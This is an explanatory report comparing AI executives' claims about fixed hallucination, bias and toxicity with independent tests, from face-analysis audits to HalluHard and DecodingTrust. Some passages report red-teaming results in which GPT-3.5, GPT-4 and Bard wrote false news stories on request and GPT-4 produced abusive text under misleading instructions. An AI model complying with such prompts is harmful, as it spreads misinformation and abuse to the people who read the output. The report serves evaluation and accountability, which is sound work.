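# AI company leaders' claims that safety problems are solved, compared with independent measurements

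## What the leaders claim and how outsiders measure it

Heads of artificial intelligence (AI) companies have said at various times that they had largely fixed, or would soon fix, the known faults of their systems, including invented facts, abusive language and prejudice. Over the same years, university researchers, newsrooms, auditors and regulators tested many of these systems independently. Their results sometimes support the company's claims and sometimes contradict them, and fairly often the company and the outside testers measured different things.

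A claim and a test result from February 2026 show how far apart the two can be. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, told CNBC: "AI became super useful, no longer hallucinating." Hallucinating means stating something false as fact. The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang claims AI no longer hallucinates, apparently hallucinating himself* called the statement untrue, but allowed that he may have meant that models now err much less often. The same month, *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reported results for 17 set-ups of leading models on a new and deliberately hard test. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, hallucinated at a rate of 30.2%. Without search, the model's rate was 60.0%.

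Huang's company supplies the laboratories that build the leading models but is not one of them. IEEE ComSoc's *Nvidia CEO Huang* (2026), which dates the interview to 6 February, notes that Nvidia had put $10 billion into Anthropic the year before and that Huang planned to invest heavily in OpenAI. He was discussing his customers' products and had a financial interest in their success, and none of those customers is accountable for what he said.

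### The terms

Most of the systems in dispute are large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to continue a piece of writing, which lets them answer questions. OpenAI's web page *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements that these models generate. The accompanying research paper of the same title (2025) adds that the statements are overconfident, which would exclude a wrong guess that the model marks as a guess.

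Fan and colleagues told each model to cite a source for every factual claim, then checked whether the source existed and whether it contained what the model attributed to it. They counted a claim that failed either check as a hallucination, even if the claim was true. The 30.2% is therefore not the share of statements that were false.

Toxicity means abusive, hateful or threatening output. Researchers usually score it with human raters or a classifier, a second program that rates text for offensiveness. Bias can be overt or covert. A model shows overt bias when it states a prejudice outright, for example by agreeing when someone asks whether people from a certain region are lazy. A model with covert bias might reject that question as offensive but rank a job application lower when the only change is a surname typical of that region. A tester who only asks direct questions will miss covert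 bias.

Companies try to reduce toxicity and overt bias partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose which of two answers they prefer, and a separate model learns to predict their preferences. Companies then train the language model to give answers that the separate model scores highly.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, so different models can take the same test. An audit covers more than test performance. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe it as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to establish whether its statements are accurate or whether it meets the relevant standards. They want auditors of the most advanced AI companies to have deep access to non-public information, and they judged that auditing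 in this full sense did not yet exist at the end of 2025.

### Five kinds of statement

What company leaders say about these faults falls into five kinds, and the evidence that would settle the matter differs for each.

- The problem is gone. Huang's sentence belongs here. Read literally, it falls to a single confirmed failure; a more generous reader would ask for a failure rate that ordinary users would notice. Testing can never quite confirm it. If a tester draws questions at random from real use and finds no failure in *n* answers, the most that statistics allow, at 95% confidence, is that the true rate lies below about 3/*n*. A thousand clean answers leave room for a rate of 0.3%. For a service that gives 100 million answers a day, that could still mean 300,000 faulty ones.
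- The problem is much reduced. OpenAI's page makes a claim of this kind, that GPT-5 has "significantly fewer hallucinations", and adds at once that they still occur. Here the tester needs the old model and the new one on the same questions, because a low score for the new model alone shows no reduction. Fan and colleagues' results would bear out a claim that GPT-5.2 hallucinates less than GPT-5 (58.8% against 71.8%, both without search or extended reasoning). They would sink a claim that it has stopped.
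- The system does better than people. This calls for a human group that does the same task, with the same time and materials, under the same scorer. It also matters which people. A model may beat hurried amateurs and lose to specialists, and both results would be true.
- The problem will be gone by a certain date. Nobody can test this before the date arrives, and afterwards only if the speaker said what "gone" would mean. A forecast without a threshold leaves its author free to declare success at almost any level.
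- The company has made a named fix. The right check is a retest, an outside test that someone runs after the announcement. It should include the prompts that failed before and also fresh ones of the same type, since a company can block particular prompts and leave the fault in place. A fix can also be real and narrow, so a failure somewhere else does not refute it.

Speakers move between these kinds, sometimes within one interview, and the exact wording decides which test applies.

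### Three ways to count the same errors

Even where both sides agree on what a hallucination is, "the hallucination rate" can mean several things. Suppose a hypothetical model is asked 100 questions, gets 60 right, gets 20 wrong and declines to answer the other 20. Its hallucination rate could correctly be given as 20% of all questions, 25% of the 80 it attempted, or 50% of the 40 it did not get right.

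Published tests use all three calculations. OpenAI's page reports errors as a share of all questions on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. *HalluLens* (2025), a hallucination benchmark, reports errors as a share of attempted questions, which it calls the rate "when not refused". *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, divides wrong answers by all questions the model failed to answer correctly. The table applies all three calculations to results from OpenAI and *HalluLens*. The two tests use different questions, so only the two OpenAI models can be compared with each other.

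| Model, per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, of all | Wrong, of attempts | Wrong, of those not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 60 | 20 | 20 | 20% | 25% | 50% |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 24 | 75 | 1 | 75% | 76% | 99% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini (OpenAI) | 22 | 26 | 52 | 26% | 54% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (*HalluLens*) | 9 | 8 | 83 | 8% | 48% | 9% |

OpenAI counts about a third as many errors from the newer of its two models as from the older one. Among the questions each model attempted, the error rate fell much less, from 76% to 54%. The newer model answered slightly fewer questions correctly, and it improved by declining to answer about half of all questions. This is a real gain for users who prefer "I don't know" to a false answer, but it is not an increase in knowledge.

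The choice of measure can also reverse a model's ranking. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often five models recommend software packages that do not exist. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per package mentioned, 5.02%, though its lead over the next two models was not statistically significant. It had the lowest rate per response, 2.15%, mainly because it refused 31.51% of the prompts.

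A hallucination rate can mislead readers who don't check its denominator. Jackson and colleagues report a rate of 81% for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. The model answered 39% of the questions correctly, and the 81% is the share of the remaining 61% that it answered wrongly, or about half of all the questions.

The best denominator for an error rate depends on what the rate is meant to measure. Dividing wrong answers by all questions favours models that decline often, because a model that declined everything would score a perfect zero. Dividing by attempted questions shows how far a user can trust an answer when the model gives one. Dividing by all questions not answered correctly, including those declined, comes closest to showing whether a model declines questions it can't answer correctly. Some testers also assign a score to declining. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues,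 2026) gives a model one point out of three for declining and none for describing the wrong thing altogether.

### Who ran the test

Researchers often divide testing into first-party and third-party work, as *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) does. Four grades are more useful for weighing a company's claim.

A company figure is a result that the developer measured and published about its own system, such as OpenAI's SimpleQA numbers. In a commissioned test, an outside group does the work, but the company pays for it and may decide the scope, the timing and whether the report is published. In an outside test with company access, the testers see things that customers cannot, such as an unreleased model or internal documents, and draw their own conclusions. Testers with public access only use the product as any customer would. Fan and colleagues, who work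 at European universities and research institutes, for example, used the models through the interfaces that the companies offer to software developers.

A measurement is strictly independent when people the company does not employ design, run and publish it, and the company cannot veto their report. Tests with public access usually meet this standard. Whether tests with company access meet it depends on the contract, which is rarely public. Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information. Several of them work for organisations that carry out such assessments and would gain from more demand for them, but this point is unflattering to those organisations.

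More independent evaluators tend to have less access. Brundage and colleagues write that company statements benefit from inside knowledge but lack credibility, while outsiders may be free of conflicts of interest but often cannot see enough. Most outside evaluators have only the access that ordinary users have. As a small example, *HalluHard* gives no figure for Google's models with search, because Google's search feature returned links that the researchers' checking program could not open, even though search had halved the hallucination rate for Claude Opus 4.5.

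Outside tests also have weaknesses. Many use one AI model to grade another because human checking is slow. In *HalluHard*, two annotators needed about ten hours to check some 120 claims. The automatic judge agreed with those annotators 87.9% of the time on whether a cited source supported a claim, while the annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. A gap of a point or two between models on such a test therefore means little, but the gap between a leader's claim that a problem "no longer" exists and a measured rate of 30% is large enough to matter.

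### Conditions for a fair comparison

An outside measurement can test a leader's claim only if both cover the same model version, period and conditions of use, and rely on the same definition of the fault. In practice, the two usually differ on at least one of these points.

One product name can cover several models. Among OpenAI's GPT-5 models without web search, Fan and colleagues found rates ranging from 64.8% for the version that reasons at length before it answers to 85.1% for the smallest. Companies also keep changing their systems, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding may become misleading within days or weeks. A test from last spring can't confirm or refute a claim about this autumn's model, though it may well make the claim more or less believable.

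Measured hallucination rates depend heavily on how a model is used, and even more on how difficult the questions are. On legal questions, GPT-5.2 hallucinated 46.4% of the time with reasoning off and 25.7% with reasoning at the highest setting. With web search, GPT-5's reasoning version answers 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly, which is close to the ceiling because about 3% of the benchmark's entries are probably faulty. An executive citing that result and a researcher citing *HalluHard* could both describe their evidence accurately and still disagree about whether hallucination is a serious problem.

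Huang's statement meets only one of the four conditions, since it dates from the same month as the test but names no model, definition or kind of use. Fan and colleagues chose law, medicine, research and programming, looked for obscure material, and followed each opening question with two more. Their result refutes "no longer hallucinating" as an unqualified claim. It does not measure how often people get false answers to everyday questions, so a claim that such answers had become rare would need a different test.

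### Which statements get remembered

Huang's claim made a headline because it was so bold. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia CEO Says AI Capital Spending Is Appropriate, Sustainable* (2026) covered the same interview and quoted him as saying that AI had become "useful and very capable", a claim few would dispute. Later that month, Mishra (2026), in *Jim Cramer Says Google's Gemini Messes Up His Location*, reported the CNBC presenter Jim Cramer's account of a recent conversation in which Huang said AI was roughly 90% accurate. The account is second-hand, but if it is right, Huang held a much more modest view at about the same time.

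People quote, remember and test bold statements but mostly forget modest ones, such as OpenAI's admission in September 2025 that ChatGPT also hallucinates. The statements that can now be compared with measurements are therefore not a random sample of what company leaders say. A comparison can show whether a particular statement held up, but a tally of hits and misses would be a misleading measure of how often leaders exaggerate.

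Researchers also select difficult questions for their tests. Jackson and colleagues tried their questions on leading models and used the results to keep the set difficult, and Fan and colleagues built *HalluHard* because older tests had become too easy. Harder questions help researchers tell good models apart, but they also push failure rates above what most users would see. The gap between the best-known claims and the best-known failure rates is therefore probably larger than the gap between what companies usually say and how their systems usually perform.

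## 2018 and 2019: face-analysis companies say they reduced bias, and researchers test again

The earliest clear case in which companies announced a fix and outsiders then checked it involves software that labels a person male or female from a photograph of their face. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, maker of Face++, offered this to software developers as an online service. None of the three gave benchmark results in its documentation, and the Face++ terms of use disclaimed any warranty of accuracy. Claims of a fix came only after *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) measured how often the services were wrong and which groups of people they mislabeled.

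### The first test

Joy Buolamwini of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research began by checking two existing collections of test photographs. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of the first and 86.2% of the second. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the first, so a service could mislabel all of them and still score above 95% on that collection.

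The researchers built their own test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. The portraits were public, women held a large share of the seats, and the six countries' populations lie towards opposite ends of the range of human skin colour. The steady poses and neutral or smiling faces made the pictures easy to analyse, and the researchers expected higher error rates on everyday photographs.

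The researchers sorted the faces by skin type rather than race, because racial categories differ between countries and people within one category can look very different. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of the six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. The researchers grouped types I to III as lighter and types IV to VI as darker. They ran the portraits through the three services in April and May 2017.

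| Share of faces mislabelled, 2017 | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | All faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Darker-skinned women were about a fifth of the test set but accounted for more than 60% of each service's errors. Anyone who saw only the last column would have missed this and thought the services fairly good.

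One possible explanation was picture quality, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. The researchers therefore looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were good and the parliament included both lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people. Microsoft's service misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and made no mistakes on anyone else. Picture quality therefore can't fully explain the errors, and skin colour may not either. Buolamwini and Gebru thought the services might have learned from too few examples of certain face shapes, or of certain ways of presenting as a man or a woman.

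Gebru worked at Microsoft Research, so the Microsoft figures are not strictly independent. Microsoft had the best results of the three companies, but an error rate of one in five does not suggest favouritism, and Gebru took no part in the later retest.

### What the companies announced

The researchers sent their results to all three companies in December 2017, about seven weeks before the press reported them. Face++ had not replied by early February. IBM replied that it had been working for nine months on a new version with different training data and would release it within weeks. MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades* project page reproduces part of that reply. Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson system, told the MIT Media Lab that the new model was "much more balanced in terms of accuracy". IBM also made its own copy of the parliamentary test set and reported an error rate of 3.46%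 for darker-skinned women, still the highest of any group. By June it was reporting a nearly ten-fold fall in errors.

In its first reply, on 26 June 2018, Microsoft said it had cut error rates for men and women with darker skin "by up to 20 times", and for all women by nine times. It credited broader training data and an improved classifier. The announcement did not give the error rates themselves or describe the photographs used to measure them, and the trade site ID Tech Wire remarked that Microsoft had not disclosed what differences remained. The claim of "up to 20 times" would also be true if only one subgroup's error rate had fallen that much.

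None of this came from a chief executive, and nobody said that bias was gone. The companies claimed only a large reduction.

### The retest

Raji and Buolamwini (2019) checked those claims in *Actionable Auditing* by running the same portraits through the updated services on 21 August 2018. They had not given the test set to any company. They also tested two sellers the first study had left out, Amazon and the much smaller Kairos. For each face, they took the label the service rated more likely and marked it right or wrong, excluding faces the service failed to detect.

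All three of the original companies had improved. Their error rates for darker-skinned women were now 1.5% at Microsoft, about 4% at Face++ and 17.0% at IBM. The rate was 22.5% at Kairos and 31.4% at Amazon, and neither company made any errors on lighter-skinned men.

The next table compares the companies' claims with these measurements. The figure for all women at Microsoft is an upper limit, based on the smallest improvement among the three companies in the retest. IBM's claimed reduction is calculated from the independent figure for 2017 and IBM's own figure of 3.46%.

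| Company and group | Error rate, 2017 | Error rate, August 2018 | Measured cut | Claimed cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 1.5% | 14-fold | up to 20-fold (darker skin, both sexes) |
| Microsoft, all women | 10.7% | at most about 1.0% | about 10-fold or more | 9-fold |
| IBM, darker-skinned women | 34.7% | 17.0% | 2-fold | 10-fold |

For darker-skinned women, Microsoft's claimed improvement was about one and a half times the measured one, and IBM's was about five times.

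The gap between Microsoft's claim and the measured reduction is too small to count against the company. The test set has about 270 darker-skinned women, so an error rate of 1.5% means four errors. With three, the measured reduction would have been 19-fold. If the test set is treated as a random sample, four errors are consistent with a true rate between about 0.4% and 3.8%. The published figures also imply that the new version mislabelled at most one darker-skinned man, compared with about 19 for the old one. "Up to 20 times" was a fair description, and the claim about women in general, if anything, understated the improvement.

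The gap between the two figures for IBM is too wide to be chance, but both may still be correct. Raji and Buolamwini traced the difference mainly to the confidence threshold. IBM's service gave each label a confidence score, and IBM had counted only labels that scored above 99%. In an invented example, a service mislabels 46 of 271 women, or 17%, and 40 of those errors are among the 100 faces with the lowest confidence scores. Excluding those 100 leaves six errors in 171 faces, or 3.5%. A chatbot's error count falls in the same way when it declines hard questions.

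Such a threshold is also likely to remove more faces from some groups than from others. In 2017, IBM's scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people but ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women. IBM's 3.46% error rate is useful to a developer who discards uncertain labels and has another way of handling those people, but one who accepts every label should expect an error rate nearer 17%.

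The photographs also differed, because IBM had to assemble its own copy of the test set, and its portraits or skin-type labels may not have matched the original's. A change in the software between IBM's February update and the August retest could also have contributed, but the service would have had to get much worse in those months to explain the gap.

Raji and Buolamwini took the results as evidence that publicly naming companies makes them act, since Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named, performed much as the named companies had a year earlier. This is plausible, at least for Microsoft, but the comparison is weak because nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too. And if IBM's account is right, it started work on its new model at about the time of the first test, months before it heard the results. The researchers also warned that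 a company could tune its service to pictures like these portraits without improving it as much on other pictures.

### Amazon's objections

Amazon had announced no fix before the retest and disputed the result when it appeared in January 2019. Matt Wood, general manager of artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), gave the company's reasons in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. Amazon also marketed Rekognition, its image-analysis service, to the police.

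Wood's main objection was that the researchers had tested facial analysis instead of facial recognition. Facial analysis describes a face, for example as smiling, bearded or female. Facial recognition compares faces to check whether two pictures show the same person, which is what the police want it for. Wood wrote that the two rely on different technology and different training data, so errors in one don't show how accurate the other is. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, took the same view in *Note to Press* (2019) and accused the press of confusing the two.

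Wood also complained that the paper did not state its confidence threshold, and said that results were very different at the level Amazon recommended. He added that the researchers had used an outdated version of the software, because Amazon had significantly improved it in November 2018. He said that Amazon had been unable to reproduce the results and that the researchers had not accepted its offers to discuss them.

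Wood countered the retest with two results from Amazon's own tests. Amazon had run the latest version on more than 12,000 images, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found "no significant difference in accuracy" in gender classification across the groups. It had also searched for parliamentary portraits among a million other faces and found no false matches at a 99% threshold.

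Amazon sold gender classification as a feature, and in August 2018 that feature mislabelled nearly a third of the darker-skinned women in the test. The objection about recognition is sound, and the paper's use of the phrase "commercial facial recognition products" invited it, but the objection does not change that result.

Wood's threshold argument is weaker. He cited the 99% level from Amazon's documentation, but Amazon recommended it to police forces using facial recognition, which Wood himself described as a separate tool. Raji and Buolamwini applied the same rule to all five companies, and Microsoft's error rate under it was 1.5%. Raji and Buolamwini later accepted that future audits should examine how results change with the threshold, and they warned that progress in classifying gender may not carry over to recognition.

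Both sides could be right about the software version, since the August test and Amazon's test covered different versions. Wood's post gave no error rates for the 12,000 images, so readers could not tell how accurate the new version was for any group.

In April 2019, Metz and Singer (2019) reported in *A.I. experts question Amazon's facial recognition technology* that at least 25 prominent researchers had signed a letter asking Amazon to stop selling its facial recognition technology to the police. In June, Buolamwini (2019) told a US congressional committee in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* of "corporate hostility" towards research that found bias in a product already on sale.

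### The US standards agency's test

Neither side had published an error rate for facial recognition by skin type or race. In December 2019, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, published such error rates for much of the industry in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019). NIST tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from police files, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings.

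A recognition algorithm turns each face into a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are. If the score reaches a threshold, the system declares a match. A false positive is a match between pictures of two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two pictures of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives, so Amazon's report of no false matches meant little without the number of true matches the system had missed.

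Most of the algorithms had different error rates for different groups. False positive rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually varied by a factor of less than three. On the immigration photographs, false positives were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and least common for Eastern Europeans. False positives were also more common for women than for men. A number of algorithms from China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the gaps depend partly on how developers build and train their systems. Some highly accurate algorithms for searching large databases had no detectable gap in false positives.

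Grother and colleagues agreed with Amazon that the two MIT studies had not tested recognition and that people had wrongly cited them as if they had. But their own results showed that recognition had the problem too. Because they tested so many algorithms, they could also show that large gaps were common in the industry but not inevitable, which a test of five products could not have shown.

NIST's tests could not settle the dispute about Rekognition because Amazon, unlike Microsoft, did not take part. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Federal study finds race, gender affect face-scanning tech* reported NIST's explanation that Amazon's cloud-based software did not work with the agency's testing procedures. Participating developers chose which algorithms to submit, and some sent prototypes, so a good result did not always describe a product that customers could buy. NIST has continued the tests,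 and in 2023 it split them into separate programmes for face recognition and face analysis.

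## 2023 and 2024: language models are said to be no longer toxic

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, helped give language models a reputation for abuse and prejudice. Mustafa Suleyman, who had co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and was by then running the start-up Inflection AI, discussed that reputation in September 2023 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. He recalled everyone saying that the models would always be "racist and toxic and biased". He thought events had proved the pessimists wrong, saying that "the larger they get, the better job we can do at aligning them", which means training them to behave as their developers intend.

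Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, made a milder claim at MIT on 2 May 2024. The MIT News article *President Sally Kornbluth and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman discuss the future* quotes him dismissing the complaint that the models were "spewing toxic waste all the time". He said OpenAI could make GPT-4 follow values chosen for it, "not perfectly well" but better than he had expected.

Both men claimed a large improvement, but neither said that toxicity had disappeared. Suleyman also attributed the improvement to the growing size of the models, a claim that needs separate evidence.

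### How toxic GPT-3 was

Language models' reputation for toxicity had a basis. For *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) collected about 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They cut each sentence in half and had a model continue the first half. Perspective API, a widely used commercial classifier, then estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how likely people would be to find each continuation rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to leave a discussion. The researchers counted scores of 0.5 or more as toxic. Because toxic text is fairly rare online, they included many sentences that themselves had high scores.

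Each model continued every prompt 25 times. GPT-3 produced toxic text at least once for 87% of the toxic prompts and 50% of the non-toxic ones.

This way of counting finds rare failures, but it gives much higher figures than counting single continuations would. If every prompt carried the same risk, a model that produced toxic text in only 2.7% of its continuations would have a 50% chance of doing so at least once in 25 continuations. Some prompts are riskier than others, so GPT-3's average was probably higher than 2.7%. On half of the non-toxic prompts, all 25 of its continuations were non-toxic.

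Gehman and colleagues also tried to make GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, less toxic, but no method they tried prevented toxic output completely. One of the best methods, further training on harmless text, cut the share of non-toxic prompts with a toxic continuation from 48% to 23%.

### Early attempts at a cure

A year later, DeepMind researchers got much better results on the same test, though their methods had drawbacks. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, removed toxic documents from their own model's training text and added a filter that rejected toxic outputs. With the strictest version of both, the share of toxic prompts that drew toxic text at least once fell from 87% to 8%, and the share for non-toxic prompts fell from 44% to 1%.

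Welbl and colleagues used human raters to check that toxicity itself had fallen, and not only the classifier's score. The raters agreed that it had, but they disagreed with the classifier about what remained. After the strongest measures, most of the continuations that still scored above 0.75 were false alarms, and many of them merely mentioned a minority. In one version of the model, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". The automatic score therefore exaggerated the remaining toxicity, and the researchers doubted that lowering the score further would make any difference to readers.

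Filtering the training text also made the model worse at predicting text in general, which the toxicity score does not measure. The decline was greatest for text about marginalised groups and for tweets in African-American English. A company that reports only a falling toxicity score could have made its product worse for some of the people it meant to protect.

OpenAI instead used reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used people's ratings to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. When the researchers prompted both models to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction, it was no better, and when they asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's was much more toxic than GPT-3's.

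Ouyang and colleagues also tested for bias, using two sets of paired sentences that can expose a stereotype and measuring how strongly each model preferred one sentence of a pair to the other. InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3 by this measure, and it scored as more biased when told to be respectful. The researchers suspected that the instruction had made the model more certain of its choices, whether or not they were stereotyped.

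These figures come from the company, but they are unflattering enough to be believable. They also suggest that the training mainly made the model better at following instructions, whether to be courteous or abusive.

### OpenAI's launch figures for GPT-4

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the new model was "82% less likely to respond to requests for disallowed content" than GPT-3.5, the model behind the standard version of ChatGPT, and "40% more likely to produce factual responses". The company said both figures came from internal evaluations, and the same web page listed social biases, hallucinations and adversarial prompts among GPT-4's known limitations.

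OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time on prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 also scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on factual tests designed to be difficult. OpenAI conceded that people could still get the model to break its rules.

Both launch figures are relative, so they don't show how often the model failed. An 82% reduction could be a fall from 50% to 9% or from 5% to 0.9%. If the 40% improvement and the 19-point gain describe the same factual tests, GPT-3.5 was right on about 48% of them and GPT-4 on about 67%. That would be a big gain, but GPT-4 would still be wrong on about a third of a hard set.

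### NewsGuard's hoaxes

NewsGuard, a company that keeps a database of false news stories, tested the same two models that spring and seemed to get the opposite result. In January 2023, it asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to write up 100 of these stories, often in the voice of a conspiracy theorist or a state-run broadcaster. ChatGPT wrote 80 of them, though some took up to five attempts (Brewster, Arvanitis and Sadeghi, 2023, *The Next Great Misinformation Superspreader*).

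In March the same three analysts gave GPT-4 the same 100 prompts, and it produced misinformation in response to all of them (Arvanitis, Sadeghi and Brewster, 2023, *Despite OpenAI’s Promises, the Company’s New AI Tool Produces Misinformation More Frequently*). Its answers were generally longer and more convincing than GPT-3.5's, and 23 of them carried a disclaimer, compared with 51 of GPT-3.5's. In August, *Red-Teaming Finds OpenAI’s ChatGPT and Google’s Bard Still Spread Misinformation* (Brewster and Sadeghi, 2023) reported that GPT-4 produced misinformation in response to 98 of 100 prompts and Google's chatbot Bard in response to 80.

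The difference between January and March is too large to be luck, because the models differed on 20 stories and GPT-4 did worse on all of them. The August figure adds less because it came from a random sample of NewsGuard's database, and the sample may not have contained the earlier 100 stories. A drop from 100 to 98 is also no evidence of change.

NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it contained the false story, even if the chatbot then debunked it. Some of GPT-3.5's 80 failures therefore ended with a warning to the reader. NewsGuard applied the same rule to both models, so the rule does not explain why GPT-4 did worse.

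OpenAI's 40% and NewsGuard's 100 out of 100 can both be correct, because OpenAI measured how often the model was right when the task called for a correct answer, and NewsGuard measured whether it would write a falsehood on request. A model that knows more and follows instructions more closely should give better answers to people who want the truth and write better hoaxes for people who ask for them.

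The 82% figure is harder to reconcile with NewsGuard's result, since OpenAI's policies forbade using its models for disinformation. But the figure averages over many kinds of forbidden request, and OpenAI's examples of refusals concern bombs and dangerous chemicals. GPT-4 could have become much stricter about weapons but laxer about hoaxes without the average showing it. NewsGuard's tests therefore don't refute the 82% figure, only the impression it might give that GPT-4 had become safer in every area.

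These results are weak evidence about ordinary use. Brewster and colleagues wrote that they wanted to show how propagandists could exploit the chatbot, and that they were not measuring what a typical user would see. They used the phrase "toxic misinformation" in their headline, but they did not measure toxicity in the sense of abusive language, which a false story about a vaccine need not contain.

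### GPT-4 under ordinary and misleading instructions

*DecodingTrust* (2023), the closest outside check on the toxicity claims, compared the March 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's developer interface. It used 1,200 toxic and 1,200 non-toxic prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, and each model again responded 25 times to each prompt. The researchers ran the test once with ordinary instructions and once with misleading ones designed to elicit toxic text. The older GPT-3 received no such instructions.

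| Prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25 | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 31% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5, ordinary instructions | 1.2% | 32% |
| GPT-4, ordinary instructions | 0.3% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5, misleading instructions | 99% | 98% |
| GPT-4, misleading instructions | 100% | 100% |

GPT-3's results differ from the 2020 figures of 50% and 87% because the prompts differ. Its 100% on the toxic prompts was nearly inevitable, because they are a subset that *RealToxicityPrompts* labels "challenging", almost certainly the 1,225 on which GPT-3 and four other models had all produced highly toxic text. The non-toxic prompts are a random sample, so they give a fairer comparison. On those, the share fell from 31% for GPT-3 to about 1% for GPT-3.5 and less for GPT-4, which strongly supports what Suleyman and Altman said about toxicity.

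GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 in toxicity much less than OpenAI reported. By OpenAI's count, toxic output fell almost nine-fold, from 6.48% to 0.73%. *DecodingTrust* found a four-fold fall on non-toxic prompts, but the number of prompts that led to toxic output fell only from about 14 to about 4. It found almost no fall on toxic prompts.

The two sets of numbers are compatible because OpenAI appears to have counted single outputs, while *DecodingTrust* counted prompts with at least one failure in 25 outputs. A model that fails on 0.73% of single outputs could fail at least once on up to 17% of prompts. The mix of prompts also affects the results, and OpenAI's report does not describe the mix it used.

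Even under ordinary instructions, GPT-4 was not consistently less toxic than GPT-3.5. The researchers had both models generate two new sets of prompts that scored as more toxic than the originals. GPT-4 produced toxic text at least once for 17% of the prompts in one set and 19% in the other, compared with 7% and 13% for GPT-3.5. Both models did better on these prompts than on the original toxic ones, perhaps because they more often refuse openly abusive prompts.

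Under misleading instructions, both models failed on nearly every prompt, so the failure rates in the table can't show much difference between them, but the classifier's scores do. On non-toxic prompts, the worst of the 25 continuations scored 0.91 on average for GPT-4 and 0.76 for GPT-3.5. The score is the probability that a text is toxic, so GPT-4's worst text was more clearly toxic, though not necessarily nastier. The researchers also tried 33 different misleading instructions on the toxic prompts, and GPT-4 was again more toxic on average.

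Their explanation is that GPT-4 follows instructions more accurately, including bad ones. Ouyang and colleagues had seen the same pattern in InstructGPT the year before. On the non-toxic prompts, GPT-4 with misleading instructions did far worse than GPT-3, which had never been trained to follow instructions. Training had made polite text the default, but GPT-4 would still write abuse for anyone who gave it the right instructions.

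*DecodingTrust* also tested overt bias by asking the models whether they agreed with stereotypes about various groups. With ordinary instructions, neither model was strongly biased on most topics, but the results were uneven. For example, GPT-4 generally rejected the statement that homosexuals have HIV but frequently agreed with the same statement about women. When given misleading instructions that targeted a particular group, GPT-4 agreed with stereotypes more often than GPT-3.5 did.

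### Toxicity in ordinary use since then

Tests on everyday requests also found little toxicity. *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023) gave ChatGPT a large set of typical tasks, and the average toxicity score stayed below 0.04 for every type of task. Creative writing tasks were up to twice as likely as other tasks to produce a toxic response. The researchers did find some very toxic answers, which a low average can hide.

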